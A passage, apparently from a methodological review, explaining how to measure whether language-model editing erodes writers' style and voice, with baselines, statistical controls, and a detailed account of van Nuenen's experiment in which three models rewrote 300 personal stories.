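A researcher can use a measure of style to test whether an edited text keeps enough of its author's style to be traced back to its source. Van Nuenen compared each edited story with all 300 source stories and counted how often the nearest one was its own source. Random guessing would be right once in 300 tries. GPT-5.4's edits were matched correctly well above that rate, and the other two models' edits were matched at close to the rate of random guessing.

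The measure has to exclude content, or the names and events would reveal the source. Van Nuenen used seven summary numbers for each text: mean word length and, for two-, three- and four-character sequences separately, their variety and the share that occur only once. A second run used word-based features and gave similar results. The main text calls this run Burrows's Delta, which compares z-scores word by word, but the supplement describes a set of function-word and vocabulary measures instead.

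A failed match is weaker evidence than it looks. When seven numbers describe each of 300 stories, many of the sources lie close together, so a modest change can leave an edited text closer to another source than to its own. A uniform change can also cause failed matches. Suppose three writers average 12, 15 and 18 words per sentence, and a model adds three words to each average, giving 15, 18 and 21. The first writer's edited text now matches the second writer's source, and the second's matches the third's, even though the differences between the writers are unchanged.

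Subtracting the average shift from every edited text before matching would correct all three. If the matches still fail, the model has probably compressed or scrambled the differences between writers.

### Comparing with the author's other writing

Matching needs only one text per person. If a researcher has several, a more direct test is whether the edited text is closer to the author's other writing than to other people's:

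margin = average similarity to the author's other texts − average similarity to other people's texts

Baumler and colleagues used this comparison in a study of 81 people. Unlike in most tests of editing, a model wrote the first drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apology letters, and the participants edited them to sound like themselves. The participants also wrote texts without the model. Editing made the drafts more similar to the participants' unassisted writing.

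The drafts moved more toward the participant's own writing than toward other people's. If they had only become more human in some general way, they should have moved about equally toward everyone's. Shared topics are an unlikely explanation, because each person did different tasks with and without the model.

When a model edits human writing, the researcher should first calculate the margin for the source texts. A margin of 0.20 for the sources and 0.05 for the edited texts would suggest that most of what set the authors apart on this measure is gone. But if the margin is near zero for the sources, the measure never distinguished these authors, and a low margin after editing is not evidence that the model removed their differences.

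### Predicting traits of the author

Writing also contains clues to an author's age, sex, politics or first language. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict such traits from original texts, then tested them on the edited versions. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases that the classifier finds. They took a fall in F1 as evidence that editing weakens these clues.

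The meaning of such a fall depends on which features the classifier uses. Sourati and colleagues used weighted word counts and ada-002 embeddings, both of which carry a lot of information about topic. A classifier may be able to identify the party of a speaker in Congress from the subject of the speech alone. A classifier limited to function words and punctuation would test voice more directly, though it would probably score lower on the original texts.

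The classifier should also be independent of the editor. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested whether classifiers could still identify authors' native languages from research abstracts after three language models had rewritten them. Two of the three models also served as classifiers, so no model classified an abstract it had rewritten.

Conclusions can also depend on whether researchers test results separately or pool them. *Secret Keepers* (2024) tested classifiers one at a time, corrected for the number of tests, and rarely found a significant decline. Sourati and colleagues pooled the runs for each trait and found a significant decline for all six. The findings are compatible, because a small average decline is much easier to detect in thousands of pooled runs than in a single classifier.

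### Retraining on edited texts

A classifier trained only on originals can fail on edited texts even if they still contain all the information needed to tell the groups apart. Suppose younger writers use 4 contractions per 100 words and older writers use 2. The classifier learns to label anyone above 3 as young. A model then halves everyone's contractions, to 2 and 1, so the classifier labels every writer as old. If the groups are the same size, it is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, even though a cutoff of 1.5 would still separate them perfectly.

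Sourati and colleagues trained their classifiers on the original texts and found that editing pushed predictions toward older age groups. A uniform shift of this kind would produce that result, but so would the model erasing signs of youth, so the result doesn't show which happened.

A second classifier, trained on edited texts and tested on other edited texts, is needed as a control. *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, by Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022), shows how much difference this can make. The researchers took 100 posts by each of 15 bloggers and trained a classifier to name the author, mostly from word and letter statistics, function words and parts of speech. Random guessing would be right 6.7 per cent of the time. They then altered the posts with two programs designed to hide authorship. DS-PAN simplifies sentences by fixed rules,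 and Mutant-X makes repeated small changes, keeping those that make a classifier less likely to identify the author.

| Classifier trained on | Originals | DS-PAN texts | Mutant-X texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| A mix of both programs' texts | not given | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Texts from the same program | not given | 68.6% | 75.7% |

Retraining the classifier on the same program's output recovered about 69 per cent of the accuracy lost to DS-PAN and 97 per cent of that lost to Mutant-X. Most of the apparent loss of identity therefore came from the classifier's unfamiliarity with altered text. The study predates the use of chatbots for editing, and it tested whether a classifier could identify the author among 15 people, not traits like age. A language model that rewrites whole paragraphs may well remove more of a writer's identity. But without retraining the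 classifier, researchers can't tell how much of a drop in accuracy reflects a real loss of identity.

For a fair result, the training texts should come from the same model and instruction as the test texts, because training on the mixed set gave worse results. No version of a test text should appear in the training set. The results of both classifiers are worth reporting. The one trained on originals roughly resembles a reader who doesn't know that a model edited the text, so its errors suggest how such a reader might misjudge the author. The retrained one estimates how much information about the author remains in the edited text.

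Sourati and colleagues also calculated the correlations between word categories and traits separately for the original and edited texts. This partly avoids the problem, because a uniform shift leaves a correlation unchanged. However, they judged each link by whether it was still statistically significant after editing. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell only from 0.064 (p = 0.020) to 0.055 (p = 0.080), yet it counts as lost. Other links weakened much more. For example, the gap between men and women in negative emotion words shrank from a *d* of 0.25 to 0.09. A direct test of the change in each correlation would separate these cases.

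### Short texts

Counts are unreliable in short texts. A writer who uses "but" 0.6 times per 100 words would be expected to use it about 1.5 times in 244 words, the average length of van Nuenen's stories. If the word turned up at random at that rate, about 23 per cent of the writer's texts of that length would have no "but" at all, even if the writer's habits hadn't changed. In 3,000 words the expected count is 18, and the actual count would typically vary by about 4 either way. Van Nuenen cites advice to use 2,500 to 5,000 words for Delta, which is far longer than most emails.

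Counting character sequences helps with short texts, because a 244-word text contains over a thousand of them. Researchers can also join several texts by one author, as Sourati and colleagues did with Facebook posts. Averaging over many texts reduces the noise, so even texts too short to judge individually can contribute to evidence about a model's tendencies. Across 300 stories, for example, the average count of "but" would have a standard error of about 0.07 on a mean of 1.5.

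Some measures of vocabulary also change with length. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. A 100-word text with 70 different words has a ratio of 0.70. Repeating the whole text once would lower the ratio to 0.35 without changing the vocabulary. The ratio falls less sharply in real texts as they get longer and words recur. So when a model shortens a text, the ratio tends to rise even if the wording is no richer. Sourati and colleagues included this ratio in their measure of complexity, and one of their instructions was to make the text more concise.

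MTLD depends less on the total length of the text because it is the average length of a run of words that keeps its type-token ratio above 0.72. Cutting the source and edited texts to the same length before measuring also works.

Other measures react sharply to small edits of short texts. Honoré's R is

*R* = 100 × log *N* / (1 − *V*₁/*V*)

where *N* is the number of words, *V* the number of different words and *V*₁ the number that occur exactly once. A text of 244 words with *V* = 130 and *V*₁ = 90 has an *R* of about 1,787, using natural logarithms. Suppose a model finds five words that occur twice and replaces one occurrence of each with a new synonym. Now *V* is 135, *V*₁ is 100 and *R* is about 2,120, a rise of 19 per cent. Five synonyms are a real change, but a reader might not think the vocabulary a fifth richer.

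### Do these counts measure voice?

When people say that an edit "doesn't sound like me", they may mean that it lost a joke, added a politeness they would never use, or dropped a detail that only they would have noticed. They seldom mean that the rate of "but" changed. One of van Nuenen's examples shows how counting such markers can miss a change of voice. The writer describes messaging a stranger online out of worry. Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructed to preserve the author's voice, added lines like "Something inside me shifted" and "Maybe especially strangers." The edited passage still has plenty of contractions, so counting them would show little change, but the narrator sounds like someone else. Van Nuenen accepts that the markers are only proxies for voice and that it is unclear which of the shifts readers would notice.

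Habits are a large part of what many scholars mean by style. Baumler and colleagues use the linguists David Crystal and Derek Davy's definition of style as a selection of language habits that characterise an individual. People are also imperfect judges of style. Baumler and colleagues cite earlier work in which automatic measures often captured style better than human raters did. Their own participants tended to accept edited drafts as being in their own style, though the measures still detected traces of the model. So when an automatic measure and a person disagree, either could be wrong.

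Researchers should check any measure of voice against human judgement. They could show people who know an author's writing two unlabelled edits of the same text and ask which sounds more like her. If the measure reflects voice as readers hear it, these readers should usually choose the version it places closer to her other writing. The author can make the same choice separately, since she may care about habits her readers never noticed. A marker that shifts a lot without affecting either choice may still help to identify an author, but it is poor evidence that her voice has changed.

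## Baselines and controls

When a model edits a set of emails and the rate of "I" falls, the model may tend to remove first-person writing, but the drop could have other explanations. The model may have copied the text badly, or produced one odd version that it wouldn't produce again. The emails may have contained errors that had to be fixed, or a human editor might have cut just as many pronouns. Researchers use baselines to measure how much change each of these produces by itself.

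### Asking for no change

The simplest control is to ask the model to return the text unchanged. Any difference in the output is then a copying error. Without this control, a researcher could mistake copying errors for revisions.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, tested whether models could reproduce passages from contracts, scientific papers and code character for character. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest large commercial model they tried, reproduced only 56 per cent of the contract items exactly. Models typically substituted a plausible but wrong word partway through or continued past the end of the passage. But the contract task also required finding the right clause and putting it into a structured format. Fine-tuning on such tasks raised one small model's score on contracts from 16 to 96 per cent. Much of the difficulty therefore probably came from the task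 rather than from copying.

Models can also make mistakes when asked only to copy text. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro made many mistakes copying long strings of two symbols, and more when the strings were more repetitive. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that leading models copy random strings accurately but fail on repeated ones. Ordinary prose is seldom this repetitive, so copying errors are probably rare in a 200-word email. They may be more common in long documents with tables or boilerplate.

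This control can also expose faults in the measuring software. If a model returns curly apostrophes where the source had straight ones, and the software recognises only straight ones, it will count every contraction as removed.

### Repeating the same edit

Re-run noise is the variation between edits when the same model gets the same text and instruction more than once. Much of it depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely next word, but its output still varies a little. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) attributes this to tiny differences in how hardware rounds numbers, which can change one word and therefore everything after it.

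*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how much outputs vary between repeated runs. At temperature 0, gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24 per cent of runs and llama3.1-8b in about 9 per cent. At 0.7, almost every run was different. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, notes that some reasoning models don't accept temperature 0. Most people use a model at its default temperature, so a realistic test includes several runs at that setting.

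A researcher needs more than one edit of each text to distinguish a model's tendency from an accident. If ten grammar edits of the self-driving-car essay all removed "perhaps", the model would clearly tend to remove it from that essay, but a single removal among the ten would look like an accident. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, generated several corrections of each text and kept only the individual changes that appeared in enough of them. This reduced needless corrections, so some over-editing is random variation between runs. A test should still score each version separately, because a user normally gets only one.

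Van Nuenen had the models rewrite each of 50 stories three times and reports the intraclass correlation, the share of a marker's variation that lies between stories rather than between repeated rewrites of the same story. The paper gives a median of 0.83 across markers but also says that most markers exceeded 0.90, which can't both be true of the same set of values. Either figure suggests fairly stable rewrites. But the correlation can be high simply because the stories differ a lot from one another, so it's useful to also report how much repeated rewrites differ in the marker's own units.

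Re-runs are less useful for estimating an average shift across many texts. For *N* texts with *K* edits each,

standard error of the mean shift = √((*B*² + *W*²/*K*) / *N*)

where *B* is the standard deviation of the underlying shifts between texts and *W* the standard deviation between repeated edits of one text. Suppose *B* is 1.5 and *W* is 0.9. With 100 texts edited once each, the standard error is 0.17. Editing each text five times lowers it only to 0.16, at the cost of 400 more edits. Adding 100 new texts instead lowers it to 0.12.

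### Necessary corrections

A rule-based corrector uses fixed rules to correct errors such as doubled words or missing apostrophes. Its output shows how much correcting plain errors alone changes a measure. For example, changing "dont" to "don't" throughout a text may raise the count of contractions without changing the writer's voice. Without this baseline, a researcher may mistake necessary corrections for distortion by the model, especially when the writers are still learning the language.

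*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes the standard this baseline represents, which is to correct only clear errors and not try to make the text more fluent. *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?* made a similar comparison between corrections by a GPT tool, Grammarly and a human editor on text from two draft papers by Ugandan researchers. However, Grammarly isn't purely rule-based, and two papers are too few to establish a general pattern.

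Fixed rules miss errors that depend on the meaning of a sentence, such as "effort" where the writer meant "effect". The baseline therefore underestimates how many corrections a text needs. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting errors into a correct text, so that they know the smallest set of changes that would correct it.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, did this with computer code. They put one or two small bugs into each of 400 working programs, asked models to fix them, and calculated

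excess distance = *D*(*x*, *y*) − *D*(*x*, *g*)

where *x* is the program with the bug, *y* the model's repair, *g* the original program and *D* the share of the code that differs. The excess averaged 0.195. It fell to 0.131 when the researchers asked the models to keep as much of the original code as possible.

An excess can come from a valid alternative fix as well as from needless edits. Zhu and colleagues had people check 100 repairs with a large excess. Of the cases the checkers could decide, 82 per cent contained needless edits and the rest were valid alternative fixes. The share of valid alternatives would probably be higher in prose, because a clumsy sentence usually has more good repairs than a one-line bug.

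### A human edit under the same instruction

Human editors also do more than correct errors, so researchers need a reference edit to tell whether a model's changes are unusual. A person makes this edit to the same source text, and it shows how much change ordinary editing produces.

The person and the model need the same instruction. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing only the wording of the prompt shifted GPT between minimal correction and free rewriting for fluency. If a person is told to "fix the grammar" and the model is told to "improve this", the comparison may mostly measure the difference between the instructions.

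In *Can ChatGPT do the same?*, professional editors revised four letters, and ChatGPT then revised the same letters under three prompts. One asked for a reader-focused text, one specified a reading level, and one set out the steps the editors had followed. This design can show how much of the difference between the model's revisions and the editors' comes from the prompt. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study of 86 revised student essays, by contrast, the students worked from an expert's comments and never received a grammar-only instruction, so the model's grammar edits had no exact human counterpart.

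### The author's other texts and unrelated texts

People's writing varies from day to day. Suppose a woman's emails contain anywhere from 6 to 11 first-person pronouns per 100 words. If a model edits one email and lowers its rate from 9.0 to 7.4, the email is still within her usual range, and her friends may not notice anything odd. A researcher who doesn't have her other emails for comparison might call every measurable shift a loss of voice.

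Comparing an edited email with the writer's normal range shows whether it is out of character, but not whether the model changed it. If the researcher instead compares each edited email with its own original, and scores fall on average across many emails, normal variation can't explain the fall. The model can also remove the variation between a writer's emails while keeping each one within her range, for example by bringing them all to a score of about 7.4.

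A high cosine similarity between a text and its edited version may mean very little without a baseline, the similarity between unrelated texts. Those texts should come from the same collection as the edits. If all the essays discuss self-driving cars, the baseline should compare essays by different students, which will probably be much more similar than random texts are. If an edited essay is no closer to its source than to another student's essay, the model has kept little more than the topic.

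### An instruction that should cause a change

If a test shows no distortion, the model may have preserved the text, or the test may be unable to detect a change. To find out which, a researcher can ask the same model to rewrite the text so that it argues the opposite case or sounds very formal. If the measure barely changes under those instructions, a lack of change under "fix the grammar" is not evidence that the edit was faithful.

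Asking the model to reverse a text's argument tests the whole procedure, including the prompt, the model and the number of texts, whereas planted changes test only the measure. But a reversed argument is a large change, and a test that detects it could still miss a lost hedge. Adding a milder request, such as "make this slightly more formal", helps show how small a change the test can detect. Even then, a result near zero shows that the shift is small only if the estimate is precise enough, so an equivalence test is needed.

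### Source texts from before 2022

All these comparisons assume that the author wrote the source text without a model's help. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers can't safely assume this about text they find online. If a model has already polished the source, a second edit may change little, and the measured shift will be too small.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that a detector classed 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, as machine-written. If a researcher used such a collection as human source texts, and a new edit did not change the machine-written ones, a true average shift of −1.6 in the human texts would appear as about −1.3 (0.79 × −1.6).

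The contamination is also uneven. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (Cong and Zhu, 2025) examined more than 627,000 research papers and found that the use of models for revision differed by discipline, gender, native language and career stage. If younger researchers had already used models to polish their papers more often, a new edit would change those papers less, and models could appear to preserve younger researchers' voices better.

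Texts from before 2022 avoid most of this, which is one advantage of the 2021 essays that Abdulhai and colleagues used. But a model may have been trained on old texts if they were published, and old texts can also be out of date. For example, a recent model's training data probably covers working driverless taxis, so the model may "correct" doubts about the technology that were reasonable in 2021. Researchers can instead have people write new texts under supervision, but this costs more and may produce less natural writing.

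### Varying topics, genres and writers

A result from one kind of text may not hold for another. In van Nuenen's experiment, contractions fell sharply in transcripts of spoken stories, with Cohen's *d* of −1.15, and less in Reddit posts, at −0.53. They hardly changed in written recollections, for which the paper gives −0.11 but describes this as a slight increase. An average over the whole collection therefore depends on the share of transcripts in it. A researcher who tested only formal recollections might have concluded that models barely change the use of contractions.

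Testing only one topic can also mislead. If every essay is about self-driving cars and the edits make the essays more favourable to them, the model may be biased towards self-driving cars or new technology in general, or it may make any argument sound more positive. Adding essays on rent control and school uniforms would help separate these explanations.

Several texts by one writer also provide less evidence than the same number by different writers, because a model is likely to treat a person's texts in similar ways. For *n* texts with *m* per writer,

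effective number of texts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the shifts of two texts by the same writer. If 30 people contribute 10 texts each and *ρ* is 0.3, the 300 texts provide about as much information about the average shift as 81 texts by 81 people.

### The excess shift

The excess shift is the mean shift under the model minus the mean shift under the reference edit. As with a single text, the source value cancels if the person and the model edited the same texts. With *y* for the model's edit, *h* for the human edit and *f* for the marker,

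excess shift = mean *f*(*y*) − mean *f*(*h*)

Researchers who compare a model's edits with human edits need to measure the source texts too. If the model's versions contain fewer pronouns than the human versions, either the model removed some or the person added some, and only the source texts show which.

For a distance, such as the share of words replaced, the same subtraction gives

excess distance = mean *D*(*x*, *y*) − mean *D*(*x*, *h*)

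and here the source text *x* remains in both terms. A distance also can't be negative, so changes in opposite directions add up when they should cancel. Suppose a person leaves the pronouns in two emails alone, while the model raises the rate by 1 in one email and lowers it by 1 in the other. The excess shift is zero, but the excess distance is 1. A model whose edits are merely erratic can therefore seem to distort texts.

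For this reason distances need their own noise baseline, which comes from the distance between two edits *y*₁ and *y*₂ of the same text by the same model. With ordinary straight-line distances, such as those between embeddings, the correction is

(consistent change)² = mean *D*(*x*, *y*)² − ½ × mean *D*(*y*₁, *y*₂)²

Random variation between edits of the same source adds once to the squared distance between the source and an edit, but twice to the squared distance between two edits. Subtracting half the squared distance between edits from the squared distance to the source therefore leaves the consistent part of the change. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance *D*² is 2 − 2cos. If the edits have an average cosine of 0.85 with their sources and 0.94 with each other, the squared distances are 0.30 and 0.12. The consistent part is then 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24, or a distance of about 0.49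 instead of 0.55.

The human edits need the same correction, which requires two human edits of each text. Even after this correction, a person and a model can move a text equally far from the source in opposite directions, so the distance between their two versions is worth reporting too.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 people each contribute one 200-word email. A human editor and a model each edit the emails with the instruction "fix the grammar". The model then edits the original emails again, with an added request to preserve the author's voice. The average rates of first-person pronouns in this example are invented.

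| Version | Per 100 words | Shift from source | Excess over human edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | 9.0 | | |
| Human edit | 8.7 | −0.3 | |
| Model edit | 7.4 | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| Model edit with voice-preserving instruction | 8.1 | −0.9 | −0.6 |

The model's versions contain 1.6 fewer pronouns per 100 words than the sources, and the human editor's versions contain 0.3 fewer. The model's excess reduction is therefore 1.3 pronouns per 100 words. If the differences between the model's and the human's versions have a standard deviation of 2.0, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the excess reduction is 0.9 to 1.7. Chance is then unlikely to explain the gap between this model and this editor, though another editor might have given a different gap.

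The rate of first-person pronouns could have fallen because the model added words, not because it deleted pronouns. A 200-word email at the source rate has 18 first-person pronouns. If the model kept all 18 and padded the email to 243 words, the rate would also fall to 7.4 per 100 words. Comparing the raw counts would show whether pronouns were deleted. Padding would still go beyond a request to fix grammar, but it's a different fault from removing the writer's references to themselves.

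Comparing the model's two edits shows that asking it to preserve the voice recovered 0.7 pronouns per 100 words, a little over half of the excess. The remaining excess of 0.6 is measured against a human editor who was not given that instruction. With it, the editor might have left the pronouns at 9.0, and the model's remaining excess would be 0.9. The table supports the claim that the instruction helps, but the researcher needs a second human edit, made with the same instruction, to measure how far the model still is from a person trying to preserve the voice.

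### Who should make the reference edit

Researchers can ask the author, a peer or a professional copy editor to make the reference edit, and the choice can change the result.

An author's own edit is a demanding standard for voice, because she knows what she meant to say and is unlikely to lose her own voice. Her edit can be a lax standard for meaning, since she is free to change her mind while revising, and a new conclusion of hers is not a distortion. She will also overlook some of her own errors.

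Fellow students and other peers are closer to the help many people would get without a model, but their edits vary enormously. Harwood (2018), in *What do proofreaders of student writing do to a master's essay?*, gave 14 proofreaders the same essay by a Chinese student and told them to proofread it as they normally would. Most were freelancers or volunteers, and only one had formal training in proofreading. Each made between 113 and 472 interventions in roughly 1,800 words. Some improved the argument as well as the language, and some introduced new errors.

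The proofreaders varied even more in how many changes they made to the text itself. The most restrained one intervened 113 times, but 84 of those interventions were questions or advice to the writer, and only 29 were changes. The most active one made 472 changes and asked no questions. Whether a model appears to edit too heavily may therefore depend on which proofreader it is compared with.

A professional copy editor is the natural standard for testing whether a model can replace a paid service. But professionals often edit for a publisher or a reader as much as for the author, and may remove contractions to follow house style. A model that matches them may therefore still remove some of the author's voice.

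For distortion of voice, the best reference seems to be the author's own edit under the same instruction, preferably with a professional edit to show which errors the author missed. If peers or professionals make the edits, several people should edit each text, so that readers can see how much the model's excess change over a human edit depends on the editor. The researcher also has to make sure that no editor uses a language model.

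Fourteen proofreaders change texts in partly different directions. A model whose changes fall within their range can still matter more than any one of them, because it may change the texts of millions of people in the same direction.

### Baselines and the claims they permit

| Baseline or control | Claim it permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request to return the text unchanged | The shift comes from editing, not faulty copying | Whether the text needed the edits |
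| Repeated edits by the same model | The model tends to make this change to this text | Whether it does so with other texts |
| Rule-based corrector | The model changed more than the plain errors | Whether a person would have done the same |
| Human edit under the same instruction | The model's edits differ from this editor's in a consistent direction | Whether other editors would agree with this one |
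| The author's other texts | The edited text is outside the author's usual range | Whether readers notice |
| Unrelated texts from the same collection | The edit stayed closer to its source than to other texts | Whether the claims survived |
| Instruction to change stance or style | The test can detect a change of about that size | Whether it can detect smaller ones |
| Source texts from before 2022 | The shift starts from writing that a chatbot hadn't already edited | Whether people write differently now |
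| Varied topics, genres and writers | The tendency holds across the kinds of text tested | Whether it holds for other models |

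## Experiments in which models rewrite existing texts

Researchers can distinguish a general tendency from a quirk of one model or prompt by having several models edit the same texts under several instructions. Van Nuenen did this with 300 personal stories and three models current in early 2026. Sourati and colleagues, who also tracked published writing over time, had three older models rewrite stories, research abstracts, essays, speeches and Facebook posts.

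### Each text as its own control

Both experiments compare each edited text with its own source, so differences between writers largely cancel out. For example, if writers' rates of contractions have a standard deviation of 2 per 100 words both before and after editing, and the two rates correlate at 0.8, the changes in rate have a standard deviation of √(2 × 2² × (1 − 0.8)), or about 1.26. The average change across 300 texts then has a standard error of 0.07. Comparing 300 edited texts with 300 unedited texts by other people would give a standard error of 0.16, and this unpaired design would need five times as many texts to reach the same precision.

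Van Nuenen's design also has each of three models rewrite all 300 stories under each of three instructions, which gives 2,700 rewrites. Every model gets the same stories, so if one model changes more than another, the reason can't be that its stories were more conversational. But the 2,700 rewrites come from only 300 stories, so they are much weaker evidence about writing in general than rewrites of 2,700 different stories would be.

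### Three hundred personal stories

The stories came from EmpathicStories, a collection of first-person accounts that includes transcribed oral histories, written recollections, Reddit posts and Facebook confessions. Van Nuenen sampled stories of at least 150 words in proportion to their sources. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each story under three instructions:

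- "Please improve the following story while preserving its meaning."
- "Please rewrite the following story."
- "Please improve the following story while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone."

Under the first instruction, each of the 13 markers moved in the same direction in all three models. All 39 shifts were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. These are some of the average changes:

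| Marker | Average change |
|---|---|
| Dashes | +326% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Variety of vocabulary (MTLD) | +53% |
| Emotion words | +14% |
| Word length | +8.5% |
| Sentence length | +7% |
| Share of function words | −8% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Contractions | −31% |

The figure for dashes looks enormous because dashes were rare in the sources. The share of stories containing a dash, which rose from 26 per cent before editing to 72 per cent afterwards, may be more informative.

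GPT-5.4 and Gemini removed four or five sentences from a typical story, while Claude added nine. Claude's sentences also got longer on average, so its versions must have been considerably longer than the sources. This makes some of the markers harder to interpret. The largest average effect was a fall in the share of a text covered by its 50 most frequent words (*d* = −1.76), and that share tends to fall as a text gets longer, even if the style stays the same.

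Editing also changed how the narrators told their stories. Verbs of action and perception became less frequent (*d* = −0.31), as did causal words such as "because" (−0.47). Abstract nouns (+0.58) and hindsight phrases such as "looking back" (+0.49) became more frequent.

Some edits changed the meaning, even though the average cosine similarities were high. In one transcript, a health insurer's finance chief says of career openings, "I wouldn't just shut yourself off to those opportunities." Gemini, told only to rewrite the story, turned this mild advice into a plea: "I urge you never to close yourself off to the unknown."

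### Asking the model to preserve the voice

Van Nuenen summarises each condition by the mean absolute effect, which is the average size of Cohen's *d* across the 13 markers, ignoring direction.

| Instruction | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Improve" | 0.60 | 1.29 | 1.45 | 1.11 |
| "Rewrite" | 0.78 | 1.15 | 1.57 | 1.16 |
| "Improve", preserving voice | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
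| Reduction with voice instruction | 38% | 28% | 33% | 32% |

Replacing "improve" with "rewrite" in the prompt made little difference, so the models don't make these changes only because they were asked to improve the text. Asking them to preserve the author's voice cut the average effect by about a third. The choice of model mattered more, since GPT-5.4 changed the stories less without the voice instruction than Claude or Gemini did with it.

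The instruction worked much better for some markers than for others. It reduced the shifts in emotion words and word length by about 55 per cent, but the shifts in first-person pronouns and function words by only 10 to 15 per cent. It almost eliminated the loss of action and perception verbs, but reduced the loss of causal words only from −0.47 to −0.39.

The results only partly fit Van Nuenen's suggestion that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. Models removed contractions under the plain instruction, but the voice instruction reduced the average loss to about zero. Even with the voice instruction, models increased the variety of the vocabulary by 35 per cent.

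When asked to preserve the writer's voice, GPT-5.4 and Claude overcorrected, adding a few contractions instead of removing them as they had before. A formal writer who makes this request could get contractions she would never use.

The effect of the voice instruction is also harder to interpret because the instruction replaces the request to preserve the meaning instead of adding to it. Anyone repeating the experiment should include both requests.

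### Checks on repetition, temperature and source type

Van Nuenen had the models repeat their rewrites of 50 stories. Connectives were the least stable feature, with an intraclass correlation of 0.66, so the finding about causal words is less reliable than the findings about vocabulary or function words.

Another check repeated 50 rewrites at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0. For each model, the 13 effects at one temperature correlated at more than 0.96 with those at another. This is good evidence that the same markers change at all three temperatures, but weaker evidence about how much they change, since the correlation would still be 1 if a higher temperature doubled every effect. Moving the instruction from the user's message to the system message, which developers use for standing instructions, gave a lower correlation of 0.82.

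All of the 13 markers except contractions also moved in the same direction in recollections, transcripts and Reddit posts, though the table that reports this covers only GPT-5.4. The recollections, which were the most formal texts to begin with, changed least. The main paper says that the transcripts changed most, but the supplement says that the Reddit posts changed most on markers of voice.

### Compression as a line

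None of these averages can show whether the stories became more alike. To test for compression, a researcher can plot each text's value after editing, *y*, against its value before, *x*, and fit a line:

*y* = *a* + *b* · *x*

If *b* is 1, every text shifts by the same amount *a* and the differences between texts stay as they were. If *b* is between 0 and 1, there is one value that editing leaves unchanged. Calling it *c* and solving *c* = *a* + *b* · *c* gives

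*c* = *a* / (1 − *b*)

Subtracting *c* from both sides of the line gives *y* − *c* = *b* · (*x* − *c*), so editing multiplies each text's distance from *c* by *b*. If *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5, for example, *c* is 3 contractions per 100 words. A chatty text goes from 5 to 4 and a formal one from 2 to 2.5, so the gap between them shrinks from 3 to 1.5.

The value that rewriting leaves unchanged may also be zero. If a model halves everyone's contractions, *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.5. The differences between writers then shrink by half, although nobody gains any contractions.

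Van Nuenen found that contractions fell in the speech transcripts and rose slightly in the formal recollections, and interprets this as a pull from both sides toward a common style. The Reddit posts don't fit this interpretation, because they started with about 4.2 contractions per 100 words, compared with 3.5 in the transcripts and 2.8 in the recollections. A single straight line relating the change to the starting rate would therefore predict the largest fall for Reddit. Instead, the transcripts lost the most, and GPT-5.4 added contractions to the Reddit posts. (The main paper reports a fall for Reddit, perhaps because it averages the three models.) No straight line fits a rise at 2.8, a fall at 3.5 and another rise at 4.2. The models may treat transcribed speech as something to clean up, so each kind of text needs its own line.

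A slope below 1 isn't enough to establish compression either. Texts rarely fall exactly on the line, and the scatter around it adds new differences:

variance of *y* = *b*² × variance of *x* + variance of the scatter

Suppose the source texts' scores have a variance of 4, the regression of edited scores on source scores has a slope of 0.5, and the scatter around that line has a standard deviation of 1.8. The edited scores then have a variance of 0.25 × 4 + 3.24 = 4.24, slightly more than before. The model has pulled high and low texts toward the middle, but it has also replaced much of the variation between writers with random variation. Researchers should therefore report both the slope and the variance.

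### Noise that flattens the slope

Measurement noise can also produce a slope below 1, even if the edit changes nothing. Suppose a researcher has a model rate every text's formality from 1 to 10, and the ratings contain some random error. A source text with an unusually high rating probably got there partly by luck. Its edited version will tend to get a lower rating, and the reverse will happen to texts with unusually low ratings. If the errors before and after editing are independent,

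fitted slope = true slope × *V* / (*V* + *E*)

where *V* is the variance of the true values in the source texts and *E* the variance of the errors. With *V* = 4 and *E* = 1, an edit that leaves every text's formality untouched has a fitted slope of 0.8. Plotting the shift against the source value doesn't avoid the problem. It turns the same slope of 0.8 into one of −0.2, as if the most formal texts had lost the most formality.

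A program can count contractions almost without error, but a count from one short story is still a noisy estimate of how often the writer usually uses them. Suppose a model rewrote each story from scratch, using contractions at exactly the writer's usual rate. A story with unusually many contractions for its writer would end up with fewer, so the slope would be below 1 even though the model had reproduced every writer's habit.

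To correct for random error in ratings, a researcher can rate each source twice independently, estimate *E* from the disagreement and divide the fitted slope by *V* / (*V* + *E*). Comparing the variances before and after editing is a useful second check. If the errors are equally large both times, they add the same amount to each variance, so they can't cause a fall in variance.

### Did the stories become more alike?

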